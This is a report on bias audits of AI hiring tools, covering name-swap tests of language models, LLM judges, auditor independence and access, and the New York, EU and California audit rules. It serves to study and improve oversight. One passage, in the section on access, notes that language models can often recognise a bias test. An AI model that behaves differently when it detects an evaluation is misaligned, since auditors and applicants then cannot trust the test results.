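The experiment's prompts lacked detailed job descriptions, its résumés covered one occupation, and its models date from 2024 and 2025. Even so, it is strong evidence that a model can pass a simple test and still treat applicants unequally in use. It also limits what can be concluded from the null results for newer models, because Vohra and Ravikiran used deliberately minimal prompts, similar to those with which Karvonen and Marks found little bias.

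### Names and other signals of identity

A model can learn a user's race or sex from more than a name. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four signals in 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice. The signals that a user was Black or White were a first name, the user's dialect, earlier conversations written by people of that race, and an explicit label such as "User is a Black male". For sex, the study used the same signals except dialect. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2, and each had to answer with yes, no or a number.

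In eight of the nine combinations of the three models and three topics, at least two signals of race gave significantly opposite results, and the same was true for signals of sex. A test with only one signal disagreed with the majority of signals about the direction of the racial gap in 32% of cases. The majority is not necessarily right, but an auditor who uses only names can't know whether another signal would reverse the result.

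Models may also fail to infer race from names. GPT-5.2 identified the user as Black 99% of the time when given an explicit label, but only 9% to 36% of the time when given a typically Black first name, depending on the list of names. The rates for first names were far below those in the Texas test, where the models saw full names throughout a long application. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure whether their models connected the names with race, so some of their null results could be due to the names signaling race too weakly.

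Changing the dialect of a text changes more than the signal of race. Tonneau and colleagues found that sentence complexity also affected the answers. OLMo never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect produced larger racial gaps in OLMo than in either of the other models. OLMo evidently responded to the way people wrote, which could still put real speakers of that dialect at a disadvantage.

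### Grading open-ended answers

A chatbot that suggests a project or writes a story doesn't accept or reject anyone, so the auditor has no selection rates to compare and must decide whether two texts differ in a way that matters. OpenAI staff designed and ran the best-documented test of this kind on six of the company's own models (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*). They took 1.1 million real prompts from ChatGPT users and generated answers for users with different names. They then used GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to judge whether each pair of answers reflected a harmful stereotype.

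Chatbots vary their answers even when the name stays the same, so some pairs of answers will look stereotypical by chance. One user asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose a chatbot suggests education projects to 60% of women and 50% of men, and engineering projects to the rest. A random pair then has a 30% chance (0.6 × 0.5) of matching the stereotype, with education for the woman and engineering for the man, and a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) of showing the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues subtract the second figure from the first, which gives 10%, the same as the difference between 60% and 50%. If the name had no effect, the result would be zero.

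By this measure, fewer than 1 in 1,000 pairs of answers to a random sample of prompts contained a harmful gender stereotype. The rate was highest when the models wrote stories, at more than 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and less than 1% for the other models. The researchers found no significant differences in the quality of answers by sex or race.

Using a model as the judge introduced errors. At first the researchers told GPT-4o which answer had gone to which group, and it labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype. When they swapped the groups, it often still called the difference a harmful stereotype, contradicting its first verdict. They solved much of this problem by hiding the groups and asking the judge to work out which answer would be stereotypical for which group. They also submitted each pair in both orders, because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first.

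Finally, they compared the judge's ratings with those of people.

| What the judge assessed | Correlation with human ratings | Same direction as human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 | 90% |
| Stereotypes about Asian people | 0.75 | 68% |
| Stereotypes about Black people | 0.67 | 74% |
| Stereotypes about Hispanic people | 0.34 | 42% |
| Which answer uses simpler language | 0.48 | 58% |
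| Which answer uses more technical terms | 0.67 | 76% |

The judge is therefore much more trustworthy on gender than on race, so the low rates of racial stereotypes are weaker evidence than the low rates of gender stereotypes. Eloundou and colleagues report that judges from other developers did not agree with people substantially better. One exception is Llama 3.1 405B, which reached a correlation of 0.69 on stereotypes about Hispanic people, twice GPT-4o's figure. The sample for gender contained only 50 pairs, and if the samples for race were about as small, chance could explain some of these differences.

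OpenAI chose the tasks, the definition of harm and the judge, and outsiders cannot repeat the test exactly because the prompts are private. In an earlier name-swap test, published in 2023, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic found that the company's Claude 2 model favoured women and minorities in yes-or-no decisions, and that instructions not to discriminate largely removed the gap. Karvonen and Marks used one of those instructions in their realistic tests and still found large gaps.

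### From a model to an employer's product

The recent tests support the narrow conclusion that changing the name in a short, simple hiring prompt seldom changes a current model's decision. An employer cannot assume the same of a résumé screener built on one of these models, because the screener's provider may have trained the model further on recruiters' scores, and the screener's prompt may describe the company and ask for only the best applicants.

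The way information reaches the model also matters. In OpenAI's test, rates of gender stereotypes were about twice as high when ChatGPT got the user's name from its memory feature as when it came from the user's custom instructions. Some hiring products use a model to summarise a résumé before a model makes the decision. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) finds that names can affect how models word such summaries and that these differences make the later decisions less stable. However, Vohra and Ravikiran got almost the same hiring results when the models submitted their decisions through a software function instead of writing them as text.

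The employer's cut-off can turn a small difference in scores into a large relative difference in selection rates. Suppose a screener's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and one group's names add one point. With a cut-off of 60 for one job, 54% of that group and 50% of the other pass, an impact ratio of 0.93, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. With a cut-off of 85 for another job, only 0.82% and 0.62% pass, and the ratio falls to 0.76, below the rule's minimum of 0.8.

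The Texas researchers saw a related pattern when GPT-3.5 scored the original applications. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants with a cut-off of 5, less often with a cut-off of 4, and at nearly the same rate with a cut-off of 3. The estimates were imprecise and the applicants may have differed in their qualifications, but a provider that reported only one cut-off could have given a very different impression depending on which it chose. An employer therefore needs the complete product tested with its own prompt, applicants and cut-offs, and tested again when the provider changes the model.

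## Who does the audit and what access they get

What an auditor can find out, fix and publish depends partly on who employs them. Cen and Alur distinguish between in-house auditors, outsiders hired by the audited organisation, and third parties it did not hire.

The term "third party" can mislead, because many companies and laws use it for any outsider. New York City's law on hiring software requires an "independent auditor", but the employer hires that auditor.

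| | In-house auditor | Hired auditor | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Potentially everything, including early designs | Whatever the contract and the client allow | Often only public information and black-box access, though regulators may be able to demand more |
| Knowledge of the system | Usually the deepest | Depends on the documents and time available | Usually the least at the start |
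| Power to get faults fixed | Can go straight to the developers, but managers can overrule | Can recommend changes | Regulators may be able to order changes, while others rely on publicity |
| Choice of questions | Managers can limit it | Negotiated with the client | Free, within the limits of access |
| Freedom to publish | Needs the employer's permission | Depends on the contract | Usually free, subject to the law and any data agreement |
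| Financial dependence | Salary | Fee, and hope of more work | None on the audited organisation, though funders may have interests |

Even an in-house auditor does not automatically see everything, because the provider usually holds the model and the deployer holds the applicants' records.

### The case for in-house audits

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and eight co-authors, most of whom worked at Google, makes the best-known case for in-house audits. It argues that outsiders usually examine a system after its release, when it may already have harmed people, and that trade secrecy hides from them many of the decisions that shaped it. An in-house auditor can question those decisions while they are still easy to change, and can advise the company not to release the system.

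Their procedure has five stages. The auditors define the system's intended use and the people it could harm, identify who is responsible for each part of it, collect documents about the data and the model, test the system, and compare the results with the company's stated principles. The auditors produce documents at each stage, so a later reader can trace who decided what.

The timing of an audit matters a great deal for some kinds of bias. An in-house auditor could have asked, before anyone trained the résumé screener with five faults, why it should predict managers' ratings. By the time an outsider notices that Black applicants get low scores, the provider may have sold the screener to hundreds of employers.

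The weakness of in-house audits is that the auditors share their employer's interests, as Raji and colleagues acknowledge. A manager who needs the product to ship can narrow the questions, overrule the findings or keep the report private. Cen and Alur describe how Facebook's news feed, in about 2017, gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes". The company's data scientists did not discover until 2019 that posts that attracted angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. The public learned of the problem only in 2021, from a whistleblower. The case did not involve bias between groups, but a company can keep a finding about race or sex private just as easily.

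Published in-house results can also be incomplete. Staff at pymetrics reported only pooled impact ratios, which hid the adverse impact that Bommasani and colleagues later found in individual positions. The staff may have acted in good faith, since the worked example in New York's official guidance also seems to merge data from different employers. Still, readers of the company's study could not have separated the results by position themselves.

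In-house and outside scrutiny can also work together. *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a Twitter tool that cropped photographs automatically. In 2020 users noticed that it favoured White faces over Black ones and women over men. Twitter had released the tool without settling whether it was biased, and later confirmed what the users had noticed.

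### What hired auditors told researchers in New York

Hired auditors are supposed to combine inside access with an outsider's judgement. Lara Groves and co-authors interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) to find out how this works in practice. They held the interviews between July and December 2023, just after New York began to enforce its law. The sample is small, some known auditors declined to take part, and the large management consultancies were not yet doing this work.

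Getting data was the main obstacle. The law puts its duties on the employer, but the provider often holds the records, so the auditor and the employer have to persuade the provider, which the law does not bind, to share them. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor". Others said non-disclosure agreements between employers and providers kept them from getting data they needed. Auditors often worked through a database or software interface that gave them only limited access.

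Some employers also held back, supplying little data at first and giving full access only after early results suggested a problem. Others had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity because they considered it too sensitive, and wrongly concluded that their systems could not be biased. One client without data on sex assumed an even split because the US population is about half male and half female. New York's rules prohibit inferred demographic data, but interviewees said that auditors often guessed race and sex from names.

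The auditor and client can also strongly influence the result by choosing which records to use. One interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". That person and others said they would never do so, but the official guidance included little about sampling.

The interviewees disagreed about what independence means. New York's law mainly requires that the auditor have no financial stake in the product or the employer. Some interviewees thought an auditor could also advise the client on reducing bias, and one said that working closely with clients improved their data and therefore the audit. Others thought an auditor should only give a verdict. Two of these refused to call themselves auditors because they sold advice, which they found more lucrative than audits. Two interviewees thought the fee itself could threaten independence.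 Many interviewees had audited companies they already had a relationship with, and some employers had used their own staff, arguing that another department counted as independent.

Groves and colleagues conclude that auditing and advice are both useful but that the law should separate them. In US financial auditing, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act already bars accountants from selling certain other services to companies they audit. The same rule makes sense for bias audits, because an auditor who helped choose a screener's cut-off has a reason not to find fault with it.

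### Regulators, journalists and researchers

Third parties can investigate questions that neither the provider nor the deployer would pay to answer. The researchers who found racial bias in the US health-care algorithm had no contact with its manufacturer until they had finished. Le Monde used freedom-of-information law to get the code for the French benefits score, which the agency had not volunteered.

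Both cases depended on unusual access, the first from a hospital and the second from a public agency. Private companies have no general duty to answer a journalist. Automated testing can breach a website's terms of service. Groves and colleagues warn that it is unclear whether US anti-hacking law permits some methods of collecting data, and they want clearer legal protection for auditors. Some online platforms have also closed the interfaces that researchers use or raised their prices.

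Regulators can have stronger powers, but they need the staff to use them. Some of the New York interviewees doubted that the city department in charge of the law was equipped to enforce it. The law can also limit regulators' access. Cen and Alur point out that California's consumer privacy law does not require companies to reveal trade secrets in their risk assessments.

Lawmakers could instead give researchers a legal right to data. The EU's Digital Services Act does this for online platforms with at least 45 million EU users. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators consider a similar right for hiring algorithms, partly because their own results may discourage other providers from sharing data voluntarily.

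### Terms that protect an auditor's independence

Evidence from vehicle testing suggests that auditors' judgement suffers when clients can switch to a competitor. In a 2013 study cited by Groves and colleagues, Victor Bennett and three co-authors found that testing stations were more lenient on exhaust emissions when they faced more competition. An employer that dislikes one auditor's standards can likewise look for another auditor.

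The simplest protection is a fee that does not depend on the findings. The university team that audited pymetrics in 2020 went further and was paid in full before delivering its results. That removes the threat of non-payment, but a commercial auditor may still hope to win next year's contract. Rotating auditors limits how long this incentive lasts. According to Cen and Alur, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to have an independent audit every year and bars the same auditor from doing more than ten in a row. This is a weak limit, because an auditor can still keep the same client for ten years.

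Accreditation covers auditors' competence as well as their independence. Groves and colleagues found no pool of certified auditors in New York, where almost any organisation without a financial stake could do an audit. They recommend official standards and a body to oversee auditors, like the one that inspects US accounting firms. They also suggest an ombudsman for disputes and a central public collection of audit reports.

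A right to publish protects the public as well as the auditor, but only if the audited company cannot veto the results. The agreement behind the 2026 pymetrics study is a good example because Bommasani and colleagues reproduce its text with the names removed. Its main terms were:

- The researchers had to show pymetrics each publication 30 days in advance. The company could remove information that it had supplied in writing and marked as confidential, but not findings. It could ask for up to 30 more days to file a patent.
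- If the findings were negative, pymetrics could begin to fix the problem and have the publication describe its efforts.
- The researchers could use the data only for the agreed project, which was mainly about whether the same people were rejected repeatedly but also allowed "various group-level analyses".
- They could not pass the data to anyone else without permission, and had to delete it within 24 hours of the end of the agreement.
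- Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice.

The agreement provided for no payment. In return for the data, the university promised to report its results to the company.

These terms protect publication better than access. The right to publish survived the end of the agreement, so pymetrics could not have suppressed completed results by cancelling. But the company could have stopped an unfinished study at a month's notice, and other researchers cannot check the work without making their own arrangement. The broad phrase about group-level analyses also mattered, because a narrower description of the project might have excluded the tests for adverse impact by race.

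The researchers also relied on pymetrics to choose the data, which included no measure of job performance, and to run its models in their simulation.

### How much access an audit needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and 20 co-authors, argues that an auditor who sees only outputs can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and may miss serious failures. An auditor with the parameters can use them to search for inputs that cause failures, examine parts of the system separately, and better understand how to repair a fault. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents, training data and internal test results. They suggest that providers can protect their secrets by letting auditors work on site or through a secure interface, without taking a copy of the model.

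Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs, mainly because only a test of the finished model produces conclusive evidence about the system people will face. Black-box tests are also cheap to repeat, can be run before release, reveal few of the provider's secrets and need little change when the provider redesigns the model.

The two positions are closer than the titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is sometimes not enough, and cite Casper and colleagues on the value of looking inside a model. An auditor with white-box access can also run the model, so the argument about conclusive evidence supports insisting on access to the finished model but doesn't justify denying auditors its parameters. The remaining dispute is over how often the extra access is worth its cost and risk.

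The access an auditor needs depends on the kind of bias. Suppose a screener penalises one combination of three details on a résumé, each with 20 possible values. An auditor who tries 500 of the 8,000 combinations at random has only about a 6% chance of finding the right one. Reading the rule or using the model's parameters to guide the search could be much faster. But even without this access, an auditor can easily find a penalty that affects many applicants, such as one for career gaps, by changing that detail and comparing the scores.

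Access to a model's parameters also helps auditors repair bias. Karvonen and Marks removed the influence of race and sex from four open language models by editing the models' activations. With black-box access, they could have measured the gaps between groups but not tried that remedy.

An auditor needs records of real people to detect label bias or unequal accuracy, or to see whom a strict cut-off excludes. Neither black-box access nor the model's parameters can reveal these faults. For many bias audits, the deployer's records are therefore the most valuable addition to black-box access.

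Cen and Alur similarly doubt that an auditor needs more than black-box access under New York's law, because the law concerns selection rates. This assumes that the auditor knows what the real applicants are like, and New York's auditors struggled to get that information.

Cen and Alur are too confident, however, when they write that black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in use. A provider could give the auditor a different version, or the auditor could leave out the employer's prompt and cut-off. Language models can also often recognise a bias test. Cen and Alur themselves list manipulation as an unsolved problem. An auditor can reduce the risk by testing the live product without warning, or by comparing the test results with a sample of real decisions.

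### Who has to supply the evidence

When records are scarce, the result of an audit can depend on what the auditor presumes. Cen and Alur compare this with the burden of proof in court. If the auditor presumes that a system complies with a standard, evidence is needed to show that it does not. If the auditor presumes the opposite, the company has to prove compliance.

Suppose the standard is an impact ratio of at least 0.8. An employer releases records of 100 men, 60 of whom passed, and 100 women, 50 of whom passed, so the ratio is 0.83. Write *m* and *w* for the men's and women's pass rates and *n* for the number of people in each group. The auditor can compare the women's rate with four-fifths of the men's:

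z = (*w* − 0.8*m*)/√([*w*(1 − *w*) + 0.64*m*(1 − *m*)]/*n*) = 0.02/0.064 ≈ 0.3.

At the usual 5% level, z must be below −1.64 to show that the true ratio is under 0.8, or above 1.64 to show that it is over 0.8. A value of 0.3 shows neither. From the same records, an auditor who presumes compliance would therefore pass the employer, while one who presumes non-compliance would fail it.

With the same pass rates, the employer would need about 2,700 men and 2,700 women to prove compliance. An employer with this burden of proof has a reason to hand over more records. New York's rules call for enough data for a "statistically significant" audit but don't specify whether auditors should presume compliance or what period the data must cover. Cen and Alur conclude that, if auditors presume compliance and so have to prove a violation, the law rewards employers for disclosing little.

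Some discrimination claims depend on intent, which statistics cannot settle. Design notes and internal messages are better evidence of why a programmer added a postcode rule. Auditors' access to these records would matter more if US courts agreed with the Office of Legal Counsel's objection to liability regardless of intent.

### When European law allows self-assessment

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must put a high-risk system through a "conformity assessment" before selling it. For hiring tools, Article 43 lets the provider do this itself, without an outside body. Except for biometrics, the same applies to the other stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, such as education, credit and welfare. The rules for these systems apply from December 2027.

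Under Annex VI, the provider confirms that its quality-management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the AI system complies, and checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied official European standards or specifications. Otherwise, an accredited outside organisation, called a notified body, must do the assessment. Medical devices and other regulated products are assessed under their own product laws, which often involve an outside body. The European Commission can later extend outside assessment to hiring and the other Annex III uses.

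National authorities can still inspect a provider that assesses itself. Article 74 gives them access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data. They can also demand the source code if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. That is more access than most hired auditors in New York described, but an authority has to decide to investigate, and it will often do so only after the system is in use. Job applicants therefore cannot be sure that anyone outside the provider tested a hiring tool for bias before its release.

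### California's rules for AI auditors

In July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the state had not yet enacted any requirement for independent AI audits. Two laws completed on 9 September 2026 set rules for auditors but still do not require audits.

The first creates a public register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an organisation needs to comply with state law. It is unclear how many bias audits meet that definition. A review of an employer's procedures for preventing unlawful discrimination probably would, but a voluntary test of how a system responds to different names might not. The law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a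 system on behalf of another party, so it seems aimed at hired auditors rather than in-house teams or journalists.

Registered auditors must not have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, other than reasonable pay for the audit. They cannot audit a system that they materially helped to design or operate, a rule that addresses the mixing of advice and auditing in New York. An individual also cannot audit work for which they had material responsibility as the client's employee in the previous 12 months. Earlier drafts would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for a year after the audit. The final law forbids them to seek or accept one only during the audit, and it has no rule on rotating auditors.

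The auditor's report must describe the scope, the results, possible remedies and any material gaps in the evidence or access. Disclosing those gaps could be particularly useful, since an impact ratio means little if the auditor never received records of the people a filter rejected. But the law doesn't require the auditor to give the report to anyone except the client, and nobody has to publish it. The state can remove auditors from the register if they break the rules. Licensed accountants can meet the reporting and independence rules by following their own profession's standards.

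The second law, *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), covers a more select group, independent verification organisations. A state agency must publish criteria for them by 1 January 2028. They may charge market rates but cannot accept payment that depends on their findings, and the companies they assess must not control their conclusions. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the scheme as voluntary, and the text confirms that no company has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit.

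Under an earlier version of this law, courts would have presumed that certified developers had taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise. Under the final version, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. The change makes sense for bias claims, since a system can pass an audit of one job or group and still disadvantage applicants in another.

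Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step towards mandatory audits and that other states are likely to act too.

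## What audits show when the provider chooses the tests

A provider that commissions a bias audit of its own product usually helps decide what the auditor tests, so it can influence the result even if the auditor is competent and every figure is correct. The best evidence comes from New York City, whose law on hiring software has led employers and providers to publish more than a hundred audits.

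### Eight choices that come before the test

Someone has to settle each of these before the auditor calculates anything:

- The claim. A provider may test whether its screener uses an applicant's sex, when the employer wants to know whether women and men pass at similar rates. A screener that ignores sex but penalises career gaps will pass the first test and may fail the second.
- The groups. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and 50 Black men, 30 Black women, 40 White men and 50 White women pass. The lower impact ratio is 0.89 whether the auditor divides applicants by race or by sex. With all four groups separate, Black women have a ratio of 0.60.
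- The metric. If a screener passes 95% of men and 90% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.95. The same screener rejects women twice as often as men.
- The dataset. A test on the résumés of recent graduates will contain few career gaps, so a penalty for gaps will hardly affect the result.
- The threshold. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio at the median is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, the women's ratio is 0.33.
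- The time period. At Barcelona's employment agency, an audit of 2022 alone would have found a much smaller gap between men and women in shortlisting than an audit of 2017.
- The model version. A provider may audit its screener in January and replace the language model inside it in March. From then on, the January results describe a product that nobody uses.
- The results to publish. A provider that has audited its screener for ten clients may publish only the three best results.

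Every auditor has to limit the scope of an audit, and a narrow audit can be honest. The university team that audited pymetrics in 2020 examined only the standard product, but it agreed on the scope in advance and published the limits with the findings.

Reporting becomes selective when someone makes these choices after seeing the results, or leaves out the results that look bad. Suppose a screener's true impact ratio is 0.75, because it passes 60% of men and 45% of women. In a random sample of 100 men and 100 women, the ratio will be 0.8 or higher about one time in three. A provider that draws five such samples and publishes only the best has about an 85% chance of reporting a ratio that satisfies the four-fifths rule. Gerchick and colleagues call this risk "discrimination-hacking", by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses until one gives a significant result.

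Published figures alone rarely show whether an auditor ran a narrow set of tests or reported only some of the results. It is easier to tell when the auditor wrote down the plan before receiving the data and the report lists every test the auditor ran.

### What New York City requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using what it calls an automated employment decision tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has audited the tool within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Enforcement began in July 2023.

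The rules that accompany the law settle some of the eight choices. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The rules do not require ratios for age or disability. If a group makes up less than 2% of the data, the auditor may leave out its impact ratio but must still report how many of its members applied and how they fared.

For tools that produce a score, the rules also set the threshold at the median of the whole sample. This makes reports easier to compare, but few employers interview the top half of their applicants. For the résumé screener with five faults, the required calculation would not use the employer's cut-off of 85 for night-shift supervisors.

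Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for bias audits. According to the city's official guidance, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers do not have to take any particular action if an audit appears to show a disparate impact, although they must still obey discrimination laws. The rules include a worked example with poor results, in which a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". White applicants have an impact ratio of 0.58, and the 12 Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. An employer with such figures could publish them and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144.

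The rules restrict the choice of data much less. Auditors must normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool's use on real applicants. These records may come from several employers, even if they were hiring for different types of job. Pooling jobs can make gaps in opposite directions cancel out. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. The rules set no minimum contribution, so an employer with 200 applicants can rely on an audit based almost entirely on other companies' records. The guidance also allows the data to cover only certain regions or periods, and says that the audit should explain why.

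If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, meaning any data that is not historical. The city has not defined statistical significance or set standards for test data. It asks only for an explanation of why the auditor used test data and where the data came from. The city's guidance refers employers that do not collect demographic data to the same exception and forbids auditors to infer race or sex. An employer that never asks applicants about either could therefore rely on test data year after year.

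A provider may hire the auditor and gather the data for an audit of its own tool. But the legal duty stays with the employer, so a provider that supplies a poor audit faces no penalty under this law.

### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues looked for every audit that employers, providers and auditors had published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city kept no central collection, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits, each of one tool for one position. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

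Auditors used historical data in 75% of the reports and test data in 16%. For the other 9%, the researchers could not tell which the auditor had used. Some of the test data could not have revealed anything about the tool. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator. If an auditor draws random scores for 1,000 men and 1,000 women, about half of each group will score above the median, and the impact ratio will almost always be above 0.9, no matter how the real tool behaves. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

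Historical data had a different weakness, because readers often could not tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the report. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from HireVue, a provider of hiring software, contained many identical figures. Gerchick and colleagues think the four companies probably published results from the same underlying analyses. DCI Consulting Group conducted every audit with repeated results. The researchers could not establish the cause of every repetition, and the pooling that the law permits is an innocent explanation for many of them. But an applicant who reads JetBlue's report may learn little about how the tool treats JetBlue's applicants.

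Many reports also left out basic facts. In 62% of the audits, the researchers could not find the job or position. In 86%, they could not find the date the employer began using the tool, although the law requires employers to publish that date. In some tables, a group's selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied.

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, which involve more and smaller groups than comparisons of men with women. A complete audit contains 23 ratios, so some will fall below 0.8 by chance even if the tool treats everyone alike. The 53% therefore does not mean that half of the tools were biased, but it does show that a published audit may still contain ratios below 0.8.

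Auditors also disagreed about how to calculate the ratio. The law defines it as a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, so it cannot exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, usually because the auditor had left some groups out when choosing the comparison group. That choice can determine whether a result looks acceptable. If a small group has a selection rate of 60%, a large group 50% and a third group 45%, the third group's ratio is 0.75 against the small group and 0.90 against the large one.

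The annual repeat audits added limited information. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of these appeared to use data from the same period as the previous report, in which case they could not have detected a change in the tool. Some employers or auditors posted the new report at the old web address, overwriting the earlier one.

### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

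An impact ratio covers only people whose race or sex the auditor knows. In 83% of the audits, that information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more people than had supplied it.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far these people could move a ratio. Suppose that *n* applicants are known to belong to a group, that *s* of them passed, and that the race of another *x* applicants is unknown. If all *x* belonged to the group, its selection rate (SR) would lie in the range

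*s*/(*n* + *x*) ≤ SR ≤ (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

The lower limit applies if all the unknown applicants failed, and the upper limit if they all passed. Dividing each limit by the top group's selection rate gives a range for the impact ratio.

For example, 45 of a group's 100 known applicants pass, the race of 50 more applicants is unknown, and the top group's selection rate is 0.5.

| Assumption about the 50 unknown applicants | Group's selection rate | Impact ratio |
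|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audits | 45/100 = 0.45 | 0.90 |
| All belong to the group and failed | 45/150 = 0.30 | 0.60 |
| All belong to the group and passed | 95/150 = 0.63 | 1.27 |

The reported ratio of 0.90 satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the true ratio could be as low as 0.60 or as high as 1.27. A ratio above 1 would mean that the group did better than the supposed top group.

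When the researchers applied this method to the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants whose group is unknown are unlikely to all belong to the same one. When they instead assumed that these applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the others, the share fell to 28%. The second figure is more realistic, though people who decline to state their race may differ from those who state it. The ranges are best read as a measure of how little can be proved from the data, not as estimates of bias.

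An auditor can narrow the range with little extra work by checking the records for how many of the unknown applicants passed. Suppose 20 of the 50 did. The group's rate is lowest, at 45/130, if the group includes all 30 who failed and none of the 20 who passed. It is highest, at 65/120, if the group includes all 20 who passed and none of the 30 who failed. With the top group's rate still at 0.5, the impact ratio must be between 0.69 and 1.08. New York's rules require auditors to report the number of unknown applicants but not how many of them passed, so readers of a published audit usually can't do this calculation. In the city's own worked example of a résumé screener, 250 people are of unknown race or sex. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.84, but it would be 0.51 if all 250 were Black and failed.

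### Employers that publish nothing

An employer can avoid a bad result even more simply by deciding that the law does not cover its software. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students examined 391 employers in late 2023. Only 18 of the employers had posted an audit report, and only 13 had posted the notice to applicants.

The others may not have broken the law. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law applies if an employer gives a screener's score 60% of the weight and an interview 40%, but it may not if each gets 50%. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them, and outsiders can't see the weights. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for the result, in which nobody outside the company can tell whether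 a missing audit is a violation.

Wright and colleagues list several other possible explanations. An employer may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have sent its notices by email. It may also have commissioned an audit, disliked the results and decided for legal reasons not to publish them. Employers have a financial incentive to withhold bad results. The researchers put the maximum penalty for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case that relied on a published audit could cost much more.

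The audits that do appear are therefore a self-selected sample. Gerchick and colleagues say that 96% of the impact ratios in the 13 separate reports collected by Wright and colleagues were above 0.8. This is compatible with the later finding that about half of audits contain a low ratio. If each of the 23 ratios in a complete audit independently had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 60% of audits would contain at least one such ratio. But we can't infer from either sample how hiring tools in general treat applicants, because employers that expected a bad result had good reason to stay out.

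### The Comptroller's audit and what followed

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found the system "ineffective".

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, and it received only two about these tools during the review period, according to the news site Hoodline (2026). One reason was that complaints did not always reach the department. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's information line, 75% of the calls never got to the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was advised to complain to the employer.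 Another likely reason is that applicants can hardly complain about a tool if nobody has told them the employer uses it.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results. All 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so neither review could detect violations by employers that had published nothing.

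The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to handle complaints better, check whether employers repeat their audits each year, and make more use of the city's technology experts. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. These details come from Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and has an interest in stricter enforcement.

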